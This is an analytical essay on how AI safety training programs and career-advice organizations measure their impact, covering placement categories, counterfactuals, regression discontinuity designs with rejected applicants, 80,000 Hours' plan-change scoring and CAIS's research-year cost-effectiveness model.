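In April 2026, *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists* argued that the field is most short of generalists, such as program managers, fieldbuilders, grantmakers, chiefs of staff and founders. Topaz, agucova and Bates wrote it for Kairos and Constellation, a center in Berkeley that hosts safety researchers. If they are right, leaving out everyone except researchers excludes the people the field most needs.

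Topaz and colleagues argue that generalists are harder to find than researchers, though they don't claim that a generalist does more good. They found only seven programs for people other than researchers, which will train about 300 fellows in 2026, while research fellowships will train at least 2,000. Those seven include Talos, Horizon and a journalism fellowship, so far fewer than 300 people are being trained to run projects. Organizations also told them that a research post often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, whereas a non-research post may draw hundreds of applications but only zero to five from people who meet the core requirements. They add that donors will soon have more money to give, and that somebody has to build the organizations that spend it.

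The vacancy figures are stronger evidence of a shortage than the small number of training programs, because many managers learn their trade outside such programs. But the figures come from unnamed organizations and the authors' own hiring, and the post also advertised a new program for generalists, the Generator Residency.

A commenter who does operations work at a think tank that covers dozens of subjects disagreed. She argued that a good program manager can learn enough about a new field in two or three weeks, and that AI safety organizations may be turning away excellent candidates by requiring familiarity with the field. Another commenter, with over 12 years' experience building organizations, reported being rejected repeatedly for lacking a background in AI safety. A co-author replied that program managers in small organizations make strategic decisions every week, that newcomers tend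 to get these wrong, and that learning the field's priorities can take months.

If the critics are right, employers are causing part of the shortage, and an introductory course could relieve it cheaply by teaching the basics to experienced managers. Topaz and colleagues are less hopeful because they say the hard-to-fill jobs need more context than a BlueDot course provides. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* partly supports them, concluding that the field probably needs more leaders, but it warns that many sources on hiring are outdated or unreliable.

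The shortage may also be shrinking. Kairos has since reported that MATS is starting a track for founders and fieldbuilders, that other new programs have appeared, and that many more people are moving from research into generalist work. If staff redesign an endpoint around the shortages of 2026, those shortages may have changed by the time alumni have jobs.

Even so, an endpoint that counts only research looks hard to defend for a general introductory course. BlueDot Impact's online event *AI Safety Needs Generalists* told learners that generalists were the field's biggest bottleneck. Under a research endpoint, anyone who took that advice and became a program manager would count as a failure. A course that produced five researchers and five generalists would score half as well as one that produced ten researchers, but if the vacancy figures are even roughly right, the mixed course may well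 have done more good. Models that value courses by the years of research they add also leave out generalists' work.

The Generator Residency set a job-placement target that includes generalists. Its organizers wrote, before the first cohort of 15 to 30 people began, that they hoped to place a majority of "job-seeking residents" in full-time roles at "impactful organizations" within 12 months of the program's end. Publishing the outcome measure, denominator and time frame in advance is good practice and rare in this field. The organizers could still count generously by deciding afterwards who had been looking for a job and which organizations are impactful. The program ended on August 28, 2026, so the result isn't due until August 2027, though Kairos already refers to "a successful first cohort" in a job listing.

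### How law schools separate the two kinds of job

US law schools have a similar problem because many of their graduates take good jobs outside legal practice. The American Bar Association (ABA), which accredits the schools, deals with this by sorting jobs into categories. *ABA Employment Status Definitions*, from the University of Texas School of Law, defines a job as "Bar Passage Required" if the graduate has to pass a bar exam and be licensed to practice law. The employer doesn't matter, so a company lawyer counts but a paralegal at a law firm does not. The ABA also includes judicial clerkships in this category.

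A second category, "J.D. Advantage", covers jobs outside legal practice for which a law degree is a distinct advantage but bar admission is not required (NALP, *JD Advantage Career Guide*, 2025). NALP, an association that collects data on legal careers, has tracked both categories for years. The last column below is the sum of the two.

| Graduating class | Bar admission required | J.D. Advantage | Both |
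|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 84.0% of jobs | 8.9% | 92.9% |
| 2010 | 79.1% | 12.3% | 91.4% |
| 2014 | 76.5% | 17.1% | 93.6% |
| 2018 | 81.5% | 13.9% | 95.4% |
| 2024 | 90.2% | 7.4% | 97.6% |

Between 2006 and 2014, the share of jobs that required bar admission fell by 7.5 points while the combined share rose slightly, so the combined figure alone doesn't show the shift away from legal practice. Part of that shift may come from labeling, because NALP called the J.D. Advantage category "JD Preferred" until the class of 2011, and schools may have sorted some jobs differently under the new name. The table leaves out graduates without jobs. Among all graduates in the class of 2024, NALP found 84.3% in jobs that required bar admission and another 6.9% in J.D. Advantage jobs, so including the second group raises the rate from 84% to 91%.

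Shared categories make outside checks much easier, though they don't remove every disagreement. The Law Reporters' *Law Graduate Employment Hits Record High Again in 2025, ABA Data Shows* (2026) puts the ABA's combined rate for the previous year at 87%, four points below NALP's, perhaps because the ABA figure excludes part-time or temporary jobs. Because law schools report in the same categories, the law professor Jerry Organ could analyze results from 185 of 191 schools in *Continuing Strong Employment Outcomes for the Class of 2025*, using data he had collected from their websites before the ABA released its own. Nobody could do that for AI safety courses, which don't publish results in common categories.

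No license separates core AI safety jobs from the rest, so the main category will always be less clear than the one for lawyers. The J.D. Advantage test would also be a poor model for adjacent work. Knowing about AI safety would help the compliance consultant, and probably the bank manager choosing a chatbot, so almost anyone who works with AI would pass. Courses would do better to copy the practice of reporting each category on a separate line. Talos, for instance, could split its 58 successes into people who work mainly on risks from advanced AI, people who do other AI policy work, and people on placements it pays for. A donor who cared only about advanced AI could then ignore the other two figures.

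## Counting only the changes a course caused

Sorting alumni into categories shows what they do now, but not whether the course contributed to it. Even if Talos reported each kind of job separately, some people in every category might have ended up in the same offices without Talos. Evaluators use the term "counterfactual outcome" for what would have happened without the course. They can't observe it, so they have to estimate it by asking alumni or by following similar people who didn't take the course.

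### Four claims inside one placement rate

Suppose four people take the same introductory course, and all four have AI safety jobs when staff check two years later:

- Ines would have stayed in banking for good.
- Tomasz would have entered the field anyway, but a year later.
- Ruth would have entered at the same time, but in a job that suited her less.
- Daniel had already planned the move and would have the same job.

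A placement rate counts four successes. The course made a difference to three of these people, and only Ines would never have entered the field without it.

Real alumni describe a similar range. Marius Hobbhahn says Apollo Research would not exist without MATS. Jesse Hoogland thinks the research agenda at Timaeus, another safety organization, would probably have emerged anyway, but more than a year later. In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 8% said the program had led to a "much higher" quality of publication. Asya Bergal quotes someone who would probably have got into AI governance anyway, but became useful much faster thanks to a grant and a fellowship.

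These are people's guesses about events that never happened, and they also depend on what comes to mind. When Bergal's team asked people in 2023 for the four main influences on their careers, 82 of 329 respondents (25%) named a university group and only 5 (2%) named the online version of BlueDot's AI Safety Fundamentals course. The low count is weaker evidence against the course than it seems, because many respondents had probably chosen their careers before it existed. University groups also taught the course, and someone who took it at Harvard might well list the Harvard group.

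### Would someone equally good have filled the job?

Ines's job might have gone to someone else if she hadn't taken it. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Thomas-Walters argues that a placement grows the field only if the person would not otherwise have entered it *and* the employer would not otherwise have hired someone equally good. Suppose a course places 20 people, 10 of whom would not have entered the field without it. If employers had an equally good second choice for 5 of those 10, the course has added 5 people.

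Even that depends on what the second-choice candidates do next. If the person who lost out to Ines finds other safety work, the field has still gained someone. The main question is whether employers create more jobs when good candidates appear. If their budgets are fixed, a course can only change who holds the jobs. If they are waiting for suitable people to expand, most placements add someone to the field. Thomas-Walters hasn't found a public test of this, though it seems quite testable. She suggests looking at how long vacancies stay open, how often employers readvertise them, how many people apply for each hire, and why searches fail.

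Replacement is probably more common in some jobs than in others. If the vacancy figures from Topaz and colleagues are right, an employer who lost a junior researcher could easily find another, but one who lost a program manager might have to leave the post empty. Founders don't fill existing vacancies. A commenter on the audit adds that some jobs are created only as fellows graduate, so a program may have helped create the job as well as train the candidate.

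None of the 17 programs that Thomas-Walters audited has published anything on replacement. The closest she found was a note from 80,000 Hours that 15 of its headhunting placements involved candidates the employer wasn't otherwise considering. She proposes asking hiring managers, when they make an offer, who else was in the final group and what they would have done if this candidate had not applied. Managers may exaggerate how much better their choice was, but they can't easily invent a shortlist. Reaching enough managers could be difficult. *New talent is coming to AI safety what happens next* (2026) draws on 25 new interviews, 18 with experienced professionals trying to enter the field and only 7 with organization leaders and talent practitioners.

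### What 17 programs publish

Thomas-Walters is a professional program evaluator who is new to AI safety and has no stake in the programs she audited. She used AI to search for each program's claims about its results, then checked every figure against the live page.

| What she looked for | Programs out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group, control group or follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
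| Outcome measures specified before a cohort ran | 0 |
| A fully loaded cost per outcome, meaning one that includes overheads | 1 |
| The response rate of the survey behind the outcome claims | 2 |
| Caveats about method beside the headline figure | 2 |

Every program that discussed its counterfactual effect did so by asking participants. Most of the 17 programs in the audit are research or policy fellowships, so it covers few introductory courses apart from BlueDot's. Some of its counts also depend on what qualifies. For example, MATS has published response rates, Arb has published them for AI Safety Camp, and ARENA makes a third if its last-day survey counts. The finding that no program used a comparison group is more secure, since nobody in the long discussion under the audit named a counterexample.

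Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that Coefficient Giving has carried out several detailed investigations of MATS's impact but never shared them. He also argued that a grantmaker with deep knowledge of AI safety might judge impact better than an outside evaluator, though he would prefer to have a capable independent team do the evaluation rather than a program or its funder. His point about expertise is strong for judging whether someone's research reduces risk, but an outsider can find out whether a rejected applicant has a safety job about as well as a grantmaker can.

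Thomas-Walters noticed that AI Safety Camp, which has little money, commissioned an outside assessment, while the far richer BlueDot publishes a rate without defining it. Kidd's explanation was that the camp needed the assessment because its fundraising was going badly. He added that MATS has the most money of the group and tries to share a lot of data. Seventeen programs are too few to establish a link between wealth and secrecy.

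In his 2024 advice for people designing courses in young fields, Jamie Bernardi, who co-founded BlueDot Impact and ran AI Safety Fundamentals, said that the impact of education is hard to measure. People take a course because the subject already interests them, he wrote, so "you'll never know the counterfactual of which steps they took because of your course". Most of his participants had read a book or a few blog posts about AI safety before they applied.

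Bernardi recommended setting more specific aims, such as the number of people who complete a project that builds toward a safety career. Such aims make the outcome clearer but don't show what caused it. He also answered critics who thought that capable people could just read the original papers. His first reply was that a course saves them time, so he was claiming that these people benefit as Tomasz did rather than as Ines did.

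"Never" seems too strong, because rejected applicants were interested in the subject too. Some of them were nearly as promising as the people who got in, and staff already have their names.

### How a regression discontinuity works

Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants on either side of the admission line, using a method called regression discontinuity:

1. Staff score every applicant before making any decisions.
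2. They admit everyone at or above a cutoff, say 70 points out of 100.
3. Eighteen months after the decision, an evaluator checks who works full time on AI safety, among rejected as well as admitted applicants. Publications can serve as a second outcome.
4. The evaluator plots the outcome against the score, fits one line to each side of the cutoff, and measures the gap between the two lines where they meet it.

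Here are some invented results, with equally many people in each group:

| Score | Decision | Works on AI safety after 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 60–64 | Rejected | 10% |
| 65–69 | Rejected | 14% |
| 70–74 | Admitted | 26% |
| 75–79 | Admitted | 30% |

Admitted applicants average 28% and rejected ones 12%, so the course seems to add 16 percentage points. But applicants with higher scores also do better within each group, by 4 points per band. If you extend both lines to the cutoff, the lower one reaches 16% and the upper one 24%. The estimated effect is the remaining 8 points, half the simple difference. In symbols:

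Y = a + τD + b(S − c) + gD(S − c)

Y is the chance of working on AI safety, S is the score and c is the cutoff. D is 1 for admitted applicants and 0 for the rest. The coefficients b and g let the slope differ on the two sides of the cutoff, and τ is the jump in Y there.

The method assumes that nothing except admission changes abruptly at the cutoff. If staff raise an applicant's score from 69 to 71 because they liked her interview, the applicants just above and just below the cutoff are no longer alike. Random scoring errors help, because chance then decides which of two similar applicants gets in.

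Scores in this field seem noisy. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher's retrospective ratings of 60 junior researchers on a ten-point scale. The early and later ratings differed by only 0.05 points on average, but the standard deviation was 1.37, so many individuals' ratings changed considerably. The two strongest performers had early ratings of "somewhat above average" and "below average". MATS found that in three cohorts, application information explained only 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows.

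### Finding a usable cutoff

Thomas-Walters writes that every program in her audit scores its applicants, rejects a large majority of them and could therefore study those who narrowly missed the cutoff. But BlueDot's 2022 course made offers to 76% of its applicants (342 of 450). Comparing applicants just above and below that cutoff would show what the course did for its lowest-scoring participants, and a course that admits everyone has no rejected applicants to compare.

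Another problem is that passing a cutoff may barely change an applicant's chance of getting in, as happened in MATS's summer 2026 round. MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* describes a composite score that determined which applicants, about 600 in all, went on to mentors, who then ranked the people they wanted. On the empirical track, mentors ranked none of the 14 lowest-scoring applicants who passed in the usual way. Comparing people just above and just below this cutoff would therefore show almost nothing about what the fellowship does. Staff also let some people through despite lower scores, and mentors ranked 11% of one such group of 118. A more useful cutoff comes later in the process, between the applicants who got offers and those just below them on the mentors' lists.

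Near-misses also reapply. MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of about 2,200 applicants to that round (26%) had applied before. People who narrowly miss one round and get into the next remain in the comparison group even though they have received the treatment. Dropping them would remove some of the most determined people from that group. The evaluator can instead keep them there and adjust the result. If all the admitted applicants and a fifth of the near-misses eventually take part, a jump of 8 points implies an effect of 10 points (8 ÷ 0.8) for people whose participation depended on the admission decision.

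### Pooling and consent

One cohort is far too small for this. A simple comparison needs about 290 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 30% in the share who work on AI safety. A regression discontinuity also has to separate the effect of admission from the effect of the score, so it needs roughly four times as many people, or nearly 1,200 on each side of the cutoff, if scores are spread evenly around it. Thomas-Walters puts cohorts at 60 for MATS, 30 for ARENA and 12 to 16 for LASR Labs.

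She therefore suggests that programs pool their data, with each recording how far applicants were from its own cutoff. If 17 programs each supplied 20 people on each side of the cutoff, a single round would yield 340 per side, enough for a simple comparison of admitted applicants and near-misses. The full design would take three or four rounds. The simple comparison is cruder, and in the invented example it would give 12 points instead of 8.

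A pooled result can't show which program works. An average over MATS and an eight-week reading course would be of little use to the people running either, so it would make sense to pool introductory courses separately. Somebody would also have to persuade the courses to cooperate. Coefficient Giving is well placed to ask because it funds many of these programs, and it has said it is considering an internal project to set and share clearer standards for how grantees track outcomes.

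Programs also need permission to use the data, because applicants gave their details for selection, not for a study of their careers. Thomas-Walters says that a program needs either fresh consent from past applicants or a documented "legitimate interests" assessment, which under European data-protection law weighs an organization's reasons against people's privacy. Asking for fresh consent could bring back the problem of missing replies. The evaluator should use coded records instead of names and should not report on individuals. For future rounds, a consent checkbox on the application form would be enough.

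A program that analyzed its own records could also withhold a bad result, as a commenter who works in global health noted. Thomas-Walters recommended publishing the outcome definitions and planned analysis before anyone sees the data. Ideally, whoever classifies people's jobs would not know who had been in the program.

Another commenter worried that readers would mistake an inconclusive result for proof that a program had failed. A study that can detect only large effects may easily miss a smaller one that still justifies the program's cost, so any report should give the range of effects consistent with the data.

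### Objections from people who run programs

A commenter who has worked with ML4Good pointed out that the method would leave out the people he cares about most. In a group of 15, he expects the best three to have more impact than the other 12 combined, and comparing the 15th and 16th applicants can't show what the program did for those three. When another commenter raised a similar worry, Thomas-Walters replied that the best applicants are also the most likely to enter the field without help, so the program may make its largest difference near the cutoff.

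Even if she is right about who enters, someone who would have entered anyway can still start a year earlier or found an organization that would not otherwise exist, as Hobbhahn believes he did. For a very productive person, either could matter more than several ordinary conversions. She accepts that her design would help a funder decide whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60, and that it may not be the best guide to whether a program should exist.

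The commenter who has worked with ML4Good also objected that cutoffs are not always arbitrary. ML4Good might run a bootcamp for 15 people because only 15 of 100 applicants met its standard, though it would have taken 25 if that many had been good enough. This is less of a problem than it seems, because the method needs applicants just above and just below the line to be similar, whatever the reason for drawing it there. The commenter expects little difference between the 15th and 16th applicants.

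Admitting people by lottery would avoid most of these difficulties, because it could include the strongest applicants. Kidd gave three reasons against doing this at MATS. He thinks very advanced AI may be only a few years away, so every cohort counts. Mentors volunteer their time and choose their own fellows, and the best mentors only want the best applicants. The most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. Others thought it unfair to turn away a top applicant at random. One supporter answered that the ranking of the best applicants is mostly noise, and that a program could give those who lost the lottery a certificate showing that they had been good enough.

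Kidd's reasons are fairly convincing for MATS, but as Thomas-Walters pointed out, none of them is a reason not to look up past near-misses. They are also weaker for an introductory course, which has no famous mentors to lose. Lotteries can be used for big decisions too. Economists are running a randomized trial of a program that brings students to Germany, a much bigger step than joining an online reading group, and they expect at least 850 participants.

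A course could make a lottery less harsh by promising the losers a place in the next round. But if that round started four months later, the trial would only measure the effect of taking the course four months sooner. To measure more than that, staff would have to ask the losers to wait until the follow-up was over.

### Time to first job as an endpoint

Kidd's other objection was that MATS mainly tries to speed up people's careers. He had made the same argument in 2024, in a reply to Arb's assessment of AI Safety Camp. He wrote that producing a researcher takes a long time and usually requires a scarce mentor. Without programs like MATS, he argued, junior researchers would get a grant, move to a research hub and hope that a mentor answered their emails. Thomas-Walters thinks this aim makes her design easier, because the time until someone's first safety job is observable and shows differences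 that a yes-or-no outcome misses.

Suppose an evaluator follows admitted applicants and similar near-misses for 30 months:

| Months since the decision | Admitted: have had a safety job | Near-misses: have had a safety job | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 30% | 10% | 20 points |
| 12 | 45% | 25% | 20 points |
| 18 | 55% | 40% | 15 points |
| 24 | 60% | 55% | 5 points |
| 30 | 60% | 60% | 0 points |

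At 18 months, the program seems to have brought 15 out of every 100 participants into the field, but by 30 months it turns out that they would all have come anyway. An evaluator can't distinguish people like Ines from people like Tomasz with a single check, so at least two are needed, the second late enough for slower starters to catch up.

Adding up the gap in the table over the whole period shows that the program saved 3.6 months per participant, or an average of 6 months for each of the 60% who found a job. Someone who expects very advanced AI within three years may consider that a large gain, while someone who expects it in thirty years probably won't.

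The comparison in the table keeps people without a job in both groups. Averaging the waiting times of only those who found jobs would be a mistake, because that average would get worse if a course helped several hesitant people into the field after 20 months.

Evaluators also need to measure outcomes from the same date for everyone, ideally the day of the admissions decision. MATS fellows spend 12 weeks in the program, and applicants who were narrowly rejected can take jobs during that time, so the program could look harmful at three months. But an evaluator who counted the fellowship itself as a first job would find a large effect whether or not the program helped. A part-time introductory course has less of this problem because participants can look for work while they take it.

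### Screening for employers

A program can also be useful to employers without changing its participants. Employers who hire a MATS alumnus know that MATS picked her from many applicants and that a mentor has watched her work for weeks. A commenter suggested that this saves them much of the cost of finding and assessing candidates. Thomas-Walters agreed and proposed asking hiring managers what they would have spent to find the same person.

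Introductory courses can do some of this as well. Bernardi lists getting to know good candidates among the benefits of running a course, and he suggests that an organization could use assignments as small work tests, as long as it tells participants. But an employer learns little from the fact that someone took a course that admits most applicants. There may also be ways to provide this service with fewer resources. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* calls for more shared recruitment, in which several organizations select from one list of candidates they have already assessed.

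Screening complicates the comparison with near-misses. Suppose an admitted applicant and a near-miss compete for the same job, and the employer chooses the admitted applicant because she has MATS on her résumé. The admitted group gains a job that the near-misses lose, so the gap between the groups grows by two jobs, but the field gains nobody. In a field with few openings, the jump at the cutoff could overstate how many people a program adds, and only evidence from employers would show by how much.

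### Comparisons since the audit

Since the audit came out, no program in it appears to have published a comparison with rejected applicants. The audit prompted ML4Good, which was not among the 17 programs audited, to release an impact assessment it had previously used only in a funding application. That assessment has no comparison group either, but ML4Good intends to follow up with applicants rejected from its next cohort.

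An older report from outside the 17 suggests that such comparisons can be awkward. It covers Future Academy, a fellowship that offered coaching and project prizes, and mentions the assessment of the control group while discussing the challenges of measuring the fellowship's impact. It warns that its conclusions could easily change within six months. It puts the cost at about $11,000 per fellow and $10,000 per "counterfactual expected career contribution". These figures imply slightly more contributions than fellows, so the second cannot be the cost of bringing one new person into the field.

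The commenter from global health suggested starting by paying rejected applicants $50 each to say what they are doing now. A simple comparison would need 290 near-misses, so paying them would cost $14,500 if everyone replied. That would be a modest expense for BlueDot, which has raised $35 million.

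## Weighting outcomes by their value

Even a perfect comparison with applicants who narrowly missed admission would count every extra job the same, whether the course had added a junior researcher or the founder of a research organization. If talent is as heavy-tailed as 80,000 Hours believes, a few people may account for much of a course's value.

A yes-or-no endpoint can't capture this, so some organizations give each outcome a weight and add up the weights. 80,000 Hours has published several attempts at this and explained why it abandoned them. It mainly advises people on careers rather than teaching courses, but a course that weighted its outcomes would run into the same problems.

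### Counting changes of plan

80,000 Hours first counted "significant plan changes". According to its *Plan change analysis and cost effectiveness*, a change qualified if someone said their confidence in pursuing a particular mission, cause or next step had shifted by at least 20 percentage points and credited 80,000 Hours, and if there was a plausible story about how it had helped. For example, someone whose chance of choosing medical school over law school rose from 55% to 75% would just qualify.

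By the end of 2013, 80,000 Hours knew of 107 such changes. Each had cost about £1,400 in spending, or about £3,500 including what staff could have donated by taking well-paid jobs instead. 80,000 Hours expected the top couple of changes to provide a significant fraction of the value, but it counted every change equally.

80,000 Hours' *New definition of a significant plan change* dropped the 20-point threshold in 2015 because confidence is hard to measure and a shift of that size doesn't match what most people mean by changing their plans. From then on, a change counted if someone said that 80,000 Hours had caused her to change her intended career path in a way she thought would increase her lifetime impact. Moving from maths to economics counted, as did deciding to give away another 10% of one's income. Taking a different internship didn't count if the person then returned to her original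 field.

The new rule was easier to apply, but it still recorded intentions, and it relied on the person's own view of what had caused the change and whether it was an improvement. Staff planned to multiply the number of changes by the average value of a change, which they would estimate every year or two. That could mislead them if the mix of changes shifted between estimates. A staff member compared plan changes to a company's customers. If some customers spend 100 times as much as others, the number of customers can grow while the business shrinks.

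### Points for larger changes

80,000 Hours rated each change and added up the ratings, calling the total "impact-adjusted significant plan changes". Its *Annual review December 2017* (2017) used ratings of 0.1, 1 and 10, and staff then introduced ratings of 100 and 1,000. Staff based each rating on how much more good they expected the person to do and how likely the person was to have made the change anyway. A typical change rated 1 was a pledge to donate part of one's income. One of the larger changes involved a law student who had considered corporate law until an adviser suggested AI policy and made introductions that led to a job offer.

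By the end of 2018, 80,000 Hours had recorded more than 2,000 changes rated 1 or higher. The shares below are calculated from its counts, excluding a few downgrades and negative ratings.

| Rating | Changes | Share of changes | Share of points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,986 | 93% | 31% |
| 10 | 133 | 6% | 21% |
| 100 | 20 | 0.9% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.05% | 16% |

The top 21 changes, about 1% of the total, account for nearly half the points. Staff chose the scale, so this doesn't prove that impact is so unequal. If the ratings had been 1, 2, 3 and 4, the same 21 changes would account for 3% of the points. 80,000 Hours had some support for its scale. It had asked donors and researchers how much money they would exchange for a change of each size, and their answers implied about $7,000 for a typical change rated 1 and over $1 million for one rated 100. By those estimates, the scale slightly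 understated the differences in value. But the estimates are opinions, and 80,000 Hours knew several reasons they might be too high.

A total that depends on so few people is unstable. 80,000 Hours recorded fewer new points in 2018 than in 2017, mainly because it didn't find another change rated 1,000. Excluding the one from 2017, new points grew by 31%.

A single course would have even more trouble. If each participant has a 1% chance of becoming someone rated 100, a course with 100 participants has a 37% chance of producing no one like that and a 26% chance of producing two or more, so two equally good courses could easily finish 200 points apart.

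### Why 80,000 Hours replaced the points

In 2019, 80,000 Hours learned that it had overstated its impact. Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at Coefficient Giving, had asked some of the people behind the highest-rated changes in more detail what they would have done otherwise, and some described a much smaller role for 80,000 Hours than it had claimed. Cotra estimated that the 2018 evaluation had overstated the organization's impact on the changes it tracked by a factor of two. 80,000 Hours then adopted a stricter standard, and its *Our mistakes* reports that five changes rated 100 or more did not meet it.

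When weights are steep, crediting the course with one change rated 100 that would have happened anyway inflates the total as much as wrongly crediting it with 100 changes rated 1. The most valuable changes may also be the easiest to misjudge, because talented people who already know others in the field have many ways to enter it. 80,000 Hours found that it had been too optimistic, especially about people with existing ties to effective altruism.

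The ratings also could not be compared across years, because staff had become stricter about what deserved a 10. When 80,000 Hours had only made a change happen sooner, the ratings did not properly account for the skills the person would have gained in the meantime. Many donors did not find the system useful, and it often gave staff little help in setting priorities.

80,000 Hours replaced it with two measures. Staff use the first, the discounted impact-adjusted peak year (DIPY), for the few changes they think account for most of the value. It expresses a change in years of work at the peak of a career, weighted by impact and discounted for work further in the future. Most of the evidence comes from case studies in which staff question the person directly. The second measure, the criteria-based plan change, is a count that staff can do more quickly and consistently. A person qualifies if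 she has taken a different job or graduate course and there was at least a 30% chance that she wouldn't have done so without 80,000 Hours.

The criteria-based measure requires an actual move, unlike the plan changes of 2015. But it is again a yes-or-no measure, and 80,000 Hours was unsure how well it tracked the most valuable changes. DIPYs account for value but take hundreds of hours to estimate and lag by years. The staff member who had run the evaluations added that two raters often disagree on the number of DIPYs, and that the same rater often gives different numbers at different times. People may also flatter the interviewer, and outsiders can't check the case studies because they are confidential.

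### The 2022 survey and current reporting

The user survey that 80,000 Hours ran in 2022 shows how quickly the numbers fall as the standard rises:

| Respondents | People |
|---|---|
| Said 80,000 Hours had increased their impact | 1,021 |
| Met the criteria for a plan change | 266 |
| Seemed to staff at least moderately impressive | 88 |
| Seemed to staff the most impressive | 19 |

Only about a quarter of those who said they had benefited met the criteria, and 19 people (2%) were in the top group. Even the 266 who met the criteria may greatly exceed the number of changes that 80,000 Hours caused. If each person had only the minimum 30% chance of not making the change without 80,000 Hours, the expected number would be about 80.

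None of these figures can be turned into a conversion rate for users. 80,000 Hours promoted the survey in its newsletter, on its podcast and in advertisements. It also emailed people it already knew it had helped to find a job, and team leads sent personal messages to people their programs had affected. This is a sensible way to find success stories, but it makes the respondents unrepresentative. Other organizations could claim credit for some of the same people, since 59% of respondents said that the Centre for Effective Altruism had also influenced their career plans.

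The staff member who had run the evaluations still had not found a single measure strong enough to rely on when they left the role, and instead weighed surveys, case studies and usage data against one another. 80,000 Hours took a similar approach when raising money to become independent. It pointed donors to its tracked plan changes, job placements and two outside surveys, and explained that it could not share much of its data because the data contained personal details.

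80,000 Hours (2025) gives mostly simpler figures in its review of 2023 to mid-2025. For 2024, it reports 578,733 hours of engagement with its content, 1,317 advising calls with an average usefulness rating of 6.03 out of 7, and 142 people who found a job or other opportunity through its job board. It also reports how often respondents to a survey of the effective altruism community named 80,000 Hours as an influence. The job placements come closest to a conversion, but the total doesn't distinguish an internship from a senior post.

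Judgments about value still affect 80,000 Hours' decisions. It spent $4.8 million on paid marketing in two and a half years, during which its newsletter grew quickly. A 2025 analysis found that the advertisements were not attracting especially promising users as cheaply as 80,000 Hours wanted, so it planned to cut marketing from about $3 million a year to $1 million. If staff had looked only at the number of subscribers, they might have kept spending as much.

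### A weighted score for one fellowship

Impact Academy, which ran the Future Academy fellowship, built its own scale because a yes-or-no measure of commitment ignored how unequal people's impact is. According to Schmidt, in *Description of primary metric*, staff put each fellow in a category before and after the program. A fellow with a sustained interest but no concrete plans scores 1, someone contributing at a junior level in a priority field scores 10, and someone contributing at a moderately senior level scores 100. Staff then estimate how much of the change was due to the program:

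Score = (category after − category before) × share due to the program

The guidelines let staff attribute only 0%, 10%, 50% or 100% of a fellow's change to the program. A fellow who rises from 2 to 10 on the scale contributes 0.8 points if staff choose 10%, or 4 points if they choose 50%, the next option up. Schmidt calls the scale a best guess, warns against treating it as a target, and expects most impact to become visible only after a year or two.

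This explains how Future Academy could report a cost of about $10,000 per "counterfactual expected career contribution", slightly less than its cost per fellow. One contribution is one point on this scale. If the program moved someone from 0 to 10 and deserved all the credit, that would count as ten contributions, at a total cost of about $100,000.

A unit is easier to interpret if it corresponds to a familiar outcome. In 2021, Animal Advocacy Careers, which recruits people for animal charities, moved from simply tracking career changes to using a unit called the ICAP. One ICAP is the value of bringing a top candidate "from seemingly nowhere" into an average role at a high-impact animal charity.

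### Counting years of research

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and fieldbuilding nonprofit, commissioned a more detailed model in 2023. It measures a program's benefit in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is 2,000 hours of work done now by a research scientist of average ability for the machine-learning community, at peak productivity, on adversarial robustness, which means making models withstand inputs designed to fool them. Other research counts for more or less than this. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* gives the expected number for one participant as:

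QARYs = s × a × ∫ h(t) r(t) p(t) d(t) k(t) dt, from t = 0 to 60 years

- s combines her chances of different research careers with a weight for each: 1 for a scientist, 10 for a professor, and 0.1 for an engineer or doctoral student.
- a is her ability relative to the average machine-learning researcher.
- h is the amount of research she does, where 1 is full time.
- r is the relevance of her topic compared with adversarial robustness.
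- p is her productivity relative to her peak.
- d is the discount for research done later.
- k is the chance that she still works in AI.

An evaluator calculates this once with the program and once without it, and the difference is the benefit. Suppose a program spends $200,000 on 10 undergraduates, each with a 2% chance of becoming a scientist for 58 years. Those who do would work on adversarial robustness with the program and on topics irrelevant to safety without it. If nothing is discounted, the program adds 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs per student, which is 11.6 QARYs in total, or 58 per $1 million.

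*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* applies the model to four programs. The Atlas Fellowship was a ten-day program for high-school students that mainly taught rationality. The undergraduate course, a summer course in machine-learning safety that CAIS has since discontinued, is the closest of the four to an introductory AI safety course. The university group is a hypothetical composite of groups like MAIA, and the stipends pay undergraduates to do safety research. The table shows QARYs per $1 million as the model adds more inputs.

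| Inputs included | Atlas | Undergraduate course | University group | Stipends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost and number of participants | 15 | 190 | 520 | 560 |
| Also the chance of each research career | 39 | 270 | 470 | 2,600 |
| Also ability and relevance | 340 | 1,000 | 2,800 | 18,000 |
| Also productivity, leaving AI and discounting | 4.7 | 19 | 140 | 340 |

The final figures correspond to 43 QARYs for Atlas, which cost $9 million, and 6.4 for the undergraduate course, which cost $330,000. The first row implies that about 55 people took the course, so the course added about 0.12 QARYs per participant, or six weeks of standard research. Atlas added about three times as much per participant but cost roughly $80,000 each, compared with $6,000 for the course.

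### Which inputs change the ranking

The four programs stay in the same order in every row, although their figures change enormously and the gaps between them also change. Stipends barely beat the university group at first, but lead by a factor of more than five once the model includes the chance of a research career. Adding productivity, departures and discounting then narrows the lead from a factor of 6.4 to 2.4.

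The discount rate affects the ranking of programs most. By default, CAIS assumes that research loses 20% of its value for each year of delay, because new fields tend to grow exponentially and researchers who arrive early can influence everyone who comes later. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* reports that the university group ranks first at very high discount rates and ties for last at very low ones. The group includes doctoral students, who will be doing research soon, while most participants in the other programs are years away from it.

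At the default rate, research in eight years is worth only 17% as much as research today. Someone who thinks the best safety work requires models that don't exist yet might instead add 20% for each year of delay, which makes research in eight years worth 4.3 times as much as research today. She and someone who uses the default rate would disagree by a factor of about 26 about the value of the same work, and better data on a course's alumni would do little to resolve the disagreement.

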